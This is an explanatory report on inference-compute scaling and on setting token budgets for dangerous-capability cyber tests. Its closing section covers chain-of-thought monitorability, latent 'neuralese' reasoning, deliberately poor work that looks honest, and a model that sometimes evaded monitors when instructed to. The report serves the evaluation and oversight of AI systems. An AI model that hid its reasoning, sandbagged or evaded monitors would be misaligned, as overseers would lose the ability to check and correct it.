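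The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but 1.6 million tokens is only 14.4 times 111,300, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude. The corrected figure is close to Jones's result for Hex, though probably by coincidence, because it counts tokens instead of operations. Models trained with more compute tend to have more parameters. If those in the higher group had three times as many, each token would take them three times the computation, and the gap in inference compute would be about fivefold.

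A more serious weakness is that the curves do not follow any one model. The ten best results at 100,000 tokens and the ten best at a million may come from entirely different models, and the models that generate more tokens are often newer. Suppose older models score 50% with 100,000 tokens and newer ones score 70% with a million. The curve would then rise by 20 points even if neither group would score higher with more tokens. The training compute figures for most closed models are also estimates by outsiders.

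OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a fairer comparison because they came out together and each has several effort settings. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train, but it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller. It scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The larger model tended to gain more on harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference compute substitutes for training least well on hard tasks, which agrees with Snell and colleagues, although the post concludes the opposite.

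Ruiloba Portilla also compared models released in different half-years. In every half-year, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. That number generally rose over time, except on a test of reasoning over long documents, and newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend.

The plateaus are weaker evidence than they look, because the longest outputs may come from wordy models rather than the best ones. AISI ran the same models at increasing budgets and found several still improving at the largest budgets it tested. The analysis that found the plateaus also leaves out repeated attempts, which Villalobos and Atkinson considered the most effective substitute for training when answers are easy to check.

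### How much recent progress comes from longer answers

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that most of the gain from training models to reason comes from the longer answers this training makes possible. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and used it to estimate what that model would have scored with as few tokens as the older one. He counted the difference between the models at that length as the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement as the gain from longer reasoning.

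| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the newer model used up to 30 times as many tokens. Ord acknowledges that a straight line cannot continue to 100%, but reports that longer reasoning still contributes more when he fits a curve that flattens out. If the newer model also had other improvements, the share due to reinforcement learning would be even smaller.

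The percentages depend on whether the calculation adds training or length first. Ord adds training first. Suppose instead that someone had first made the older model write 30 times as much on the MATH problems, and it had gained only 2 points because it had not learned to use the extra length. Length would then account for 2 of the 34 points, and training for the other 32. The measured gain needs both, so neither 82% nor 6% is the single correct share for length. Ord does establish, for this pair of models, that a user who wants most of the improvement has to pay for many more tokens with every question.

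That matters because a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users but pays for each long answer separately. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord adds that reinforcement learning scales poorly. He reads two charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement as showing that 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need roughly 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from inference.

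Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely from longer outputs but gives the 10,000 figure little weight. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and each chart has only a few points. In other work at a much smaller scale, changing the training algorithm more than doubled the gain from each increase in compute. OpenAI also had little reason to train efficiently in 2024, when reinforcement learning was a small part of total costs.

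Redwood Research counts a gain as inference scaling only if it comes from spending a higher share of what a human would cost for the same task, rather than from doing longer tasks at the same share. In its account, a model's cost at first grows in proportion to task length, as a person's does. Near the limit of the model's ability, cost rises much faster than the length of task it can complete. A new model whose cost stays proportional up to longer tasks has become more capable, even though its longest runs cost more. The author suspected that most progress in 2025 came this way, with gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad a likely exception, but illustrated this with invented data.

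A later post from Redwood Research tests the idea on METR's tasks. At the 50% time horizon, AI runs cost about 3% of what a person would cost for the same task, and this share has not risen as models improved. The horizon still doubled about every three months when the analysis capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost. The 3% figure covers only successful runs. If half of all runs fail and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each solved task still costs only about 6% of the human cost.

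Ord's result and Redwood Research's are compatible. When a model writes 30 times as much on a fixed set of mathematics problems, its cost rises as a share of human cost, so this counts as inference scaling under either definition. But the share started very low. If an expert would charge $50 and a longer answer costs 30 cents instead of 1 cent, the share rises from 0.02% to 0.6%. Developers could make that jump without approaching human prices, though they can't repeat it many times. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the 3% figure may not hold elsewhere.

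### Why prices fall while frontier runs grow dearer

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord is that the cost of reaching any particular level of performance starts high but then falls. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate equivalent to fivefold a year.

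Several changes contribute. Smaller models learn to match larger ones, models reason more concisely, better software serves more requests with the same chips, and new chips do more operations per dollar. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) adds competition between sellers as another cause, and uses open models to separate its effect from that of technical progress. It also notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from more expensive models.

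Estimates of how fast prices fall differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of benchmarks, with the cheapest model that reaches a given score. He compares his result with Scher's estimate, which uses the price per token, and with an earlier estimate from Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Fall per year | What it measures |
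|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | 9 to 900 times, median 50 | Price of a given benchmark score, without allowing for reasoning models' longer outputs |
| Scher | 82 times | Price per million tokens |
| MIRI | Median of 73 times | Price per output token × tokens used, for the full index |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Very roughly 5 to 10 times | Cost of reaching a given capability, including changes in token use |

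MIRI's figure of 73 is very sensitive to method. Giving more weight to the more precisely estimated trends raises it to about 32,000. Leaving out one score level, where the expensive o1 model distorts the trend, lowers the weighted figure to 27. Such trends start with the first model to reach a score. That model is often working near its limit at a high price, so the first price drop can be very steep.

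For planning, 5 to 10 is the safest of these ranges, because it allows for changes in the number of tokens and Epoch AI has already discounted its older estimate. Even this range may be optimistic for real work. Epoch AI warns that small models trained on larger models' outputs do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere, and that models below a certain size probably cannot be strong general agents.

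The price of a given task can fall while people who always want the newest capability pay more each year. Suppose the longest task a model can complete would take a person ten hours at $100 an hour, and the model does it for 3% of the person's cost, or $30. A year later, the best model can complete an 80-hour task, which costs $240 at the same 3%. If prices have fallen fivefold over that year, the ten-hour task now costs $6.

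Developers can also run more inference than their hardware purchases alone suggest. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

### Turning costly answers into training data

Using a lot of compute at inference can also reduce how much later inference needs. A developer uses the extra compute to get good answers from a model, then trains the model to produce such answers directly. The improved model can produce still better answers with the same amount of compute, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification uses extra compute to improve the answers, and distillation trains the improvement into the weights.

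AlphaZero learned to play this way. Its network suggests moves, search improves on those suggestions, and the network then trains on the moves the search selected. The next search starts from a better network and finds better moves. The network thus learns to immediately choose moves that it previously needed a search to find. This is why more training could replace search in Jones's experiment.

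Suppose a language model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem in a single attempt. With 64 attempts and a reliable verifier, it solves almost every such problem. Making 64 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, at 5,000 tokens per attempt, generates 32 billion tokens and about 640,000 correct solutions. For the model with 50 billion active parameters, that takes 3.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.03% of a training run of 10²⁵ operations. If training on the solutions raises the success rate of a single attempt to 40%, later users need about a quarter as many attempts for each success.

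This is the light-use case in Snell and colleagues' comparison, where a small model can use hundreds of times its normal inference compute. They suggest the same loop as future work. The outputs can also train a different model. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller open models on R1's reasoning. Epoch AI lists this kind of training as one reason prices fall.

The loop depends on the verifier. In the earlier example of a checker that passes 5% of wrong attempts, 31% of the accepted answers were wrong, and training on them would teach the model those mistakes. Problems that the model never solves supply no training examples.

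It is hard to tell from outside how far leading developers have taken this. MIRI finds the preconditions in place, since inference is cheap and models are small enough to generate a lot of text, but acknowledges that its data cannot show the loop itself. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences depend on whether developers use the new inference compute to serve customers or in training. If they use it to serve customers, the best performance stays expensive. Using it in training can improve every later answer for a one-time cost, which also complicates legal thresholds based on training compute.

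### Why heavy use favours smaller models trained for longer

A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. The best-known rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. It minimises the model's prediction error for a given amount of training compute, but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Overtraining means using more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. The developer gets less improvement from each unit of training compute, but as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, a smaller model needs less compute for each token at inference.

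Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that overtraining can cut inference compute about fivefold, with no loss of quality, by using about 16 times the training compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10²² operations produces a model with about 9 billion parameters. An overtrained model with 1.8 billion parameters can match its quality after a training run of 1.6 × 10²³ operations on about 14 trillion tokens of text. The smaller model saves roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, so the savings equal the additional training compute after about 10 trillion tokens of use. With milder overtraining, this happens after fewer tokens.

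Developers have moved steadily in this direction. Llama 2-7B trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 290 per parameter, or 14 times the Chinchilla ratio. (Roberts and colleagues mistakenly describe it as 290 times the ratio.) According to MIRI's analysis, models have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla-optimal size. MIRI also cites research suggesting that models below a certain size can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much text they train on.

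Repeated attempts strengthen the case for small models, because a smaller model can make more of them for the same money. Roberts and colleagues jointly optimised model size, amount of training text and number of attempts. In one of their tests, a heavily overtrained model with 37 million parameters could make about 27 attempts with the inference compute that a 901-million-parameter model needed for one. The two models had equal training compute, and on simple reasoning questions the small model's coverage was 58% and the large one's 18%. The advantage remained after further training on specific tasks, though the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the scores assume that someone can recognise the right attempt.

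Snell and colleagues' finding that heavy use favours the larger model is consistent with this, because in both cases heavy use justifies more training compute. In their larger model, the extra compute went into additional parameters, which increased the compute needed for every answer, whereas overtraining puts it into additional text and leaves the compute per answer unchanged.

The exchange rate also suggests how to divide a total budget. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that spends 10²⁶ operations on training and the same on inference, and can double its output by doubling either one. With a fixed total, an even split then produces the most. More generally, if each tenfold increase in training compute saves r orders of magnitude of inference compute, the best share for training is

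r / (1 + r)

This gives 55% for Jones's rate of 1.2 and 67% for a rate of 2. The trade works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and the formula assumes the developer knows how much people will use the model.

Villalobos and Atkinson also argue that a company's ordinary product may be much less capable than the same model in a costly internal project. Companies that serve millions of people have a strong incentive to keep the computation per answer low, but they, or a customer with a large budget, can run the model with far more computation on a few problems.

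## Choosing the budget for a dangerous-capability test

A model that seems harmless when limited to the compute used for an ordinary answer may be dangerous when someone pays for much longer runs. A developer or government institute that tests for dangerous abilities therefore has to decide how much inference compute to allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 20%, only the test with the larger budget would trigger them.

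A tester can work through the decision in this order:

1. Name the people whose misuse is the concern, and estimate what they could spend on one attempt and in total.
2. Run the model at several budgets, the largest of them above what those people can afford today.
3. Check whether performance is still rising at the largest budget.
4. If it is, project performance at higher budgets and give a range.
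5. Set a date for repeating the test.

Cyberattacks are the best case for seeing how this works, because software can score success automatically and AISI has published results at several budgets.

### What an attacker could spend

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated network where people or AI agents practise attacks. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, $100 buys 43 million tokens, $10,000 over 4 billion, and $1 million over 400 billion.

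An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 60 runs of median length or for one run 60 times as long. A tester can estimate the chance of success over 60 attempts from fewer ordinary runs, but can't learn what a very long run would achieve without doing one. The tester must therefore set a limit per run and also assume how many times the attacker can try.

Attackers differ in access and skill as well as money. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so its results apply to someone who has got past them or has a model without them. Help Net Security adds that better scaffolding or a person steering the agent could improve the results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A group with skilled staff may therefore achieve more than an agent working alone on the same budget.

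Few groups could spend $1 million on a single attack, so restricting a model for everyone because of them may seem excessive. Those that could, such as governments, can often hire human experts, so the model may add little to what they can already do. But a single successful attack on a hospital network or a power company could cause great harm, and a wealthy attacker can use the model against many targets at once. McFadyen and colleagues recommend examining performance at both high budgets, which show what well-resourced actors could achieve, and low budgets, which show how accessible a capability is to everyone else. A tester can do this by reporting the lowest budget at which the model reaches the worrying success rate. Officials who know more about attackers can then judge who could spend that much.

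The largest budget in the test should allow for falling prices. The assumption that seemed safest for planning was that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a test whose result is meant to hold for a year needs a maximum budget 5 to 10 times what the attacker can pay per attempt now. For an attacker who can pay $168, that maximum is $840 to $1,680.

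### The cap at which success is cheapest

AISI ran its cyber tests with Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities. They found that recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. To help choose a budget, Irregular proposed calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

An invented example shows how this changes with the cap. It assumes a price of $0.20 per million tokens, and runs stop as soon as they succeed:

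| Cap per attempt (tokens) | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $0.50 | 1% | $50 |
| 10 million | $1.90 | 8% | $24 |
| 50 million | $8 | 40% | $20 |
| 200 million | $24.50 | 50% | $49 |

A low cap on each attempt ends nearly every one before it can succeed, while a very high cap lets much of the money go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake or met a problem the model can't solve. As the cap increases, the cost per success therefore falls and then rises. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their own data on difficult tasks, and AISI suggests using the cap where that cost is lowest to get a good estimate of capability without overspending.

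That point is a sensible minimum for the cap, but the test may need a higher one. In the example, raising the cap from 50 million to 200 million tokens makes each success more expensive but increases the success rate by 10 percentage points. An attacker who can retry freely would choose the cheaper setting, but one who expects the first failure to alert the defenders would pay $24.50 for a better chance. The lowest point for a whole set of tasks also depends mostly on the easier ones, since they supply most of the successes. If one dangerous task needs 150 million tokens, a model can't complete it under a cap of 50 million.

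Raising the budget adds a modest cost per run. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, every run cost less than $60. Irregular's runs, limited to 1,000 turns, averaged less than $1 on easy challenges, up to $20 on most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few.

### Cyber time horizons at two budgets

AISI also measures cyber ability as a time horizon, but at a success rate of 80% instead of the 50% in METR's figures. AISI calculated this horizon at two token budgets:

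| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The current frontier | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

With 20 times as many tokens, the horizon is six or seven times as long. For a modest extra payment, a model could handle more than a full working day's work, but someone who saw only the first column might conclude that it can handle an afternoon's work at most.

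The budget also affects how fast the technology seems to be advancing. For models released over the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget. If the trend is 60% steeper than that, they double about every 2.9 months and grow 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. This conversion is rough because the 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the slope comparison. But a government that planned its defences around the slower trend could have far less time than it expected.

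AISI still uses the lower budget to track progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that a fixed cap of 2.5 million tokens makes models from different years comparable, though it understates what the newest ones can do. Even with that cap, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the cap was removed. A low cap is therefore useful for measuring trends but a poor basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

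The number of hours is much less certain than the direction of the effect. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task the models attempted. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It reported that, without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Its later estimates use a penalised fit, a method that keeps the curve within bounds when almost every attempt succeeds, so they depend partly on the strength of the penalty. The two-hour figure for the frontier is also puzzling, because Mythos Preview did well on the longest tasks with the same budget. Failures on shorter tasks or a different selection of models may explain it.

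### Completing The Last Ones

The simulated network attack in earlier sections, with its 32 steps and roughly 20 hours of expert work, is called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the first completion, in April 2026, and AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. Each model had up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

| Model | Attempts that completed the range | Average steps completed |
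|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |

Every completion took at least 30 million tokens. If AISI had capped attempts at 10 million and recorded only whether each one succeeded, every model would have scored zero, and Mythos Preview would have looked no more dangerous than its predecessors. Counting the steps completed gives an earlier warning, because a model that regularly gets halfway with 10 million tokens might finish with more.

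Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same true rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Zero successes are not very reassuring either, because a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts will fail ten in a row about 6% of the time, and an attacker who can try 20 times needs to succeed only once.

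Better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview was stronger comes from AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the first version never completed. On The Last Ones, the first version was still improving at 100 million tokens, while the newer one, which McFadyen and colleagues used, had levelled off by then at a high score. A developer that tests an early version and releases a later one may therefore need to repeat the test even if the model's name hasn't changed.

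The results apply to weakly defended networks. The Last Ones range has no active defenders, and the agent starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for setting off alerts. On a real network, an alert might end the attack, so the cost per success could be much higher.

### Projecting past the largest run

When performance is still rising at the cap, the tester has to estimate performance at larger budgets. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts with 500,000 tokens, 15% with 5 million and 25% with 50 million, and the attacker could use 500 million. The success rate at that budget will be 35% if the next tenfold increase adds another 10 points, or 25% if the curve flattens immediately. The tester could report a range of 25% to 35% and add that the true figure might be higher.

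If the threshold for stronger safeguards is 30%, this range doesn't show whether the model has crossed it. The tester can pay for some runs at 500 million tokens or treat the model as if it had. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price on Zero Energy, 20 such runs would cost at most about $23,000, which is little compared with the harm that a wrong answer could allow.

Before relying on a projection, the tester can check how well the method would have worked at a lower budget. In the example, the first two results predict 25% at 50 million tokens, which matches the third. If the model had scored 35% at 50 million, the curve would be bending upwards and a straight line would understate the model's performance at 500 million. Checking the method on several earlier models shows roughly how large its errors usually are. However, newer models have tended to gain more from large budgets than older ones, so the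 errors for a new model may be larger.

Projecting results to larger budgets works poorly when success requires a minimum amount of work. On The Last Ones, the completion rate is zero at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, so extending that line gives zero at any budget. The number of completed steps rises more smoothly, so it is the better quantity to project. But a model can get stuck on one part of a range, which leaves its ability on the rest unknown. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower, so its failure doesn't show how well it would handle the industrial systems the range focuses on.

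Expert judgement can fail too. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in every run that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. The range was somewhat easier than AISI intended, because a mistake in its router settings gave the models a better starting position. It also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' main protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. These conditions limit what the result shows about real networks, but the models still solved the range sooner than AISI had predicted.

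### How falling prices date a result

A test result can go out of date even if nobody improves the model, because attackers can buy more computation for the same money. Let an attacker have $100 for each attempt. If a successful run currently costs more than that, the time until it becomes affordable is

months = 12 × log(cost now ÷ $100) ÷ log(yearly fall in price)

The yearly fall here is the factor by which the cost of the same capability drops in a year, so it is 5 or 10 for the range used above. The first two costs in the table are the median costs of solving Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, and the third is invented:

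| Cost of a successful run now | Affordable if prices fall 5 times a year | Affordable if prices fall 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| $168 | In 4 months | In 3 months |
| $429 | In 11 months | In 8 months |
| $10,000 | In 34 months | In 24 months |

A careful tester who found a cost of $429 would therefore schedule the next test within eight months, but even that could be too late. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's, a drop that would take about seven months if prices fell fivefold a year. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and AISI published its results for both models on 1 December, so this drop took three months at most. New models arrive at irregular times and can cut costs sharply, so testers should run a new test after a major release even if the scheduled date is months away.

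Using the median cost can also give a date that is too late. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $50, so an attacker with $100 per attempt already has some chance of success. A limit of $300 per run would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, but a defender would still have to worry about the cheaper ones. A tester should therefore report the spread of costs and calculate separate dates for the cheapest quarter of runs and for the median.

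Models with openly published weights also limit how long a result stays valid. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who cites AISI's estimate that these models are four to six months behind the frontier. He therefore expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027. A developer's restrictions on its own model will not stop someone from running one of those. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

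### Writing a budget into safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that specify which safeguards each dangerous capability requires. Brown argues that these frameworks, like benchmarks, should account for realistic high-compute use. A threshold based on what a model "can" do is hard to apply if nobody has decided how much compute the model may use.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows why choosing a budget is difficult. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold in its Preparedness Framework. It explained that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them against a wide range of well-defended targets without step-by-step human direction. This description covers the tools, the targets and the amount of human help, but not the budget.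 A model that needs $200 to do this and one that needs $2 million would both fit it, but the cheaper model poses a more widespread danger.

The omission matters most for borderline models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy, but it might have succeeded with a larger budget if it was still advancing when its runs ended. Success would have been less likely if its progress had stopped well before then. If a framework named a budget, testers would know how long to continue before recording a failure.

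A threshold with no budget can also be too strict, because nearly every model "can" find a serious flaw with unlimited attempts. Brown's word "realistic" avoids this by tying the budget to what someone might plausibly spend. For example, a revised threshold might be that a model succeeds in at least 20% of attempts on a well-defended range, with each attempt costing no more than $1,000 at prices on the day of the test.

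An advantage of stating the limit in dollars rather than tokens is that when prices fall, the same $1,000 buys a longer run at the next test, just as it does for an attacker. A limit of 100 million tokens would stay the same even as real attackers became able to afford more. The published results should still include the token count so that outsiders can repeat the test and compare models.

Companies have reasons to resist a fixed budget: they know little about what criminals or governments would spend, and any figure will look arbitrary when a model falls just on the wrong side of it. A company that sets its own budget could choose one low enough for its models to pass. An outside institute could set the figure instead, or the company could publish the whole curve of results against budget, which would let others apply a different limit. Both arrangements would still require judgement, but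 outsiders could see it.

OpenAI recently had a chance to make such a change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. That same month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence about Astra as preliminary. Two weeks and several evaluations later, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold, so even its own verdict depended on how much testing it had done.

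### What very long tests cost, and what they can miss

A leading developer can afford to run these tests with large budgets. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price cost about $2,000, which is little compared with the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy. For a broader suite, such as AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five runs of each task at $10 per run would cost about $3,600. Raising the token limit tenfold would increase that to at most $36,000 if the price per token stayed the same. The total grows quickly with more models, several versions of each and enough repeats to measure low success rates, but a leading developer can still afford it. A small institute may have to use the highest budgets only on the tasks that cheaper runs leave unsolved.

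Time and containment are harder to deal with. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and a developer that tests several versions before a release may have only a few weeks. Long runs also need test environments that stay stable for days. An agent with cyber tools and a large budget also has more opportunities to act outside the test. OpenAI says a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, underscored the growing risks from capable AI systems. The incident happened during a model evaluation, so testers have to plan for the risks of running the test.

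Some abilities may appear only when a task is long and hard enough to require them. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security says none of AISI's earlier ranges had brought out these abilities. Shorter tests might never have revealed them, no matter how often AISI repeated the tests. AISI believes the models' abilities probably go beyond what the range showed.

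Tillman expects the problem to get worse if models show compute extrapolation, meaning that they keep improving at amounts of compute far above those used in training. A developer could then no longer use the length of the longest training tasks to estimate where extra compute stops helping and how far to test. An outside tester doesn't know that length anyway. The evidence for extrapolation in the leading models is still indirect, but a tester can't assume that performance stops rising at a given budget without running the test that far.

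One partial remedy is to start an agent in the middle of a task, with the files and notes that a successful run would have produced by then. If a task takes ten days, the tester can run only the last two. This shows whether the model can handle the later stages, but it leaves out the errors and lost details that build up over a real run. A model that succeeds from the middle might still fail when it has to get there by itself. Several full-length attempts, even if too few for a precise success rate, would show whether that happens.

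## How extra reasoning affects oversight and safe behaviour

Anyone who lets a model run for days also needs to know what it is doing. Longer written reasoning gives an overseer more evidence, and in some experiments it has made models harder to misuse. But some kinds of extra computation produce no text, and long runs have led to misconduct that shorter tests did not reveal.

### What an overseer can read

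Written reasoning helps with oversight because a standard network has to write down the intermediate results of any long reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains this with a plan that takes 1,000 layers of processing, each building on the last. A 100-layer network needs at least ten passes, so it must write at least nine intermediate results as tokens that someone can read. If the network ran its layers four times per token, it would need to write only two.

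Between loops, the intermediate result is a list of thousands of numbers that researchers can't yet read reliably. Many researchers call this kind of latent reasoning "neuralese".

A model's written reasoning can also fail to show what an overseer needs to know. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures, legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer). It treats faithfulness (whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer) as a separate property. For example, a model might take an answer from a hint in the prompt and then write a clear, complete argument that never mentions the hint, which would mislead the overseer.

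### Reasoning length and detection

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses tests that Guan and colleagues developed in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the task includes a hint, and the monitor judges whether it influenced the answer. In others, the problem has few valid solutions, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In a third kind, the monitor judges a property of the result, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests.

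The score combines two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that detects 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero.

Scores generally rose as the chains of thought got longer, and OpenAI notes that Guan and colleagues found the same. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Each point on OpenAI's curves comes from a different effort setting, so the curves are better evidence about the effect of raising a budget than a comparison of answers that happened to be long or short. However, the results are averaged over tests, and a higher setting may change what the model does as well as how much it writes.

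Severe harm, such as the destruction of data, is often detectable from a model's actions alone. Deliberately poor work is much harder to detect this way because it looks like an honest failure.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it said in *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed.

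In three of the tests, the gap between the models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length. The gap remained in two others, where the change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers but its written reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

At medium effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test, partly because it reasons much more briefly. A customer who changes models but keeps the same effort setting may therefore leave the monitor with less reasoning to examine.

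Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a setting with no reasoning, but the same ability lets a model leave more out of its written reasoning at other settings.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Such control makes the reasoning text less trustworthy as evidence, though models generally have less control over longer chains. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

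OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This is only partly reassuring, because monitorability also fell in the standard tests, where nobody asked the model to hide anything. OpenAI also says that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol, which matters for the overall risk.

### What technique caused the alarm

Two days before the release, The Information had reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which repeats layers as Huginn does. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) traces the claim to an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it. He replied that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI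 referred him to this reply.

Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, treats looping as a fact. He reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm the claim, but the statements he quotes from Pachocki don't mention looping. On 9 September, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, was still writing of "architecture rumors". As of early September 2026, the claim was plausible and OpenAI had not denied it, but the company had published no description of the design that outsiders could check.

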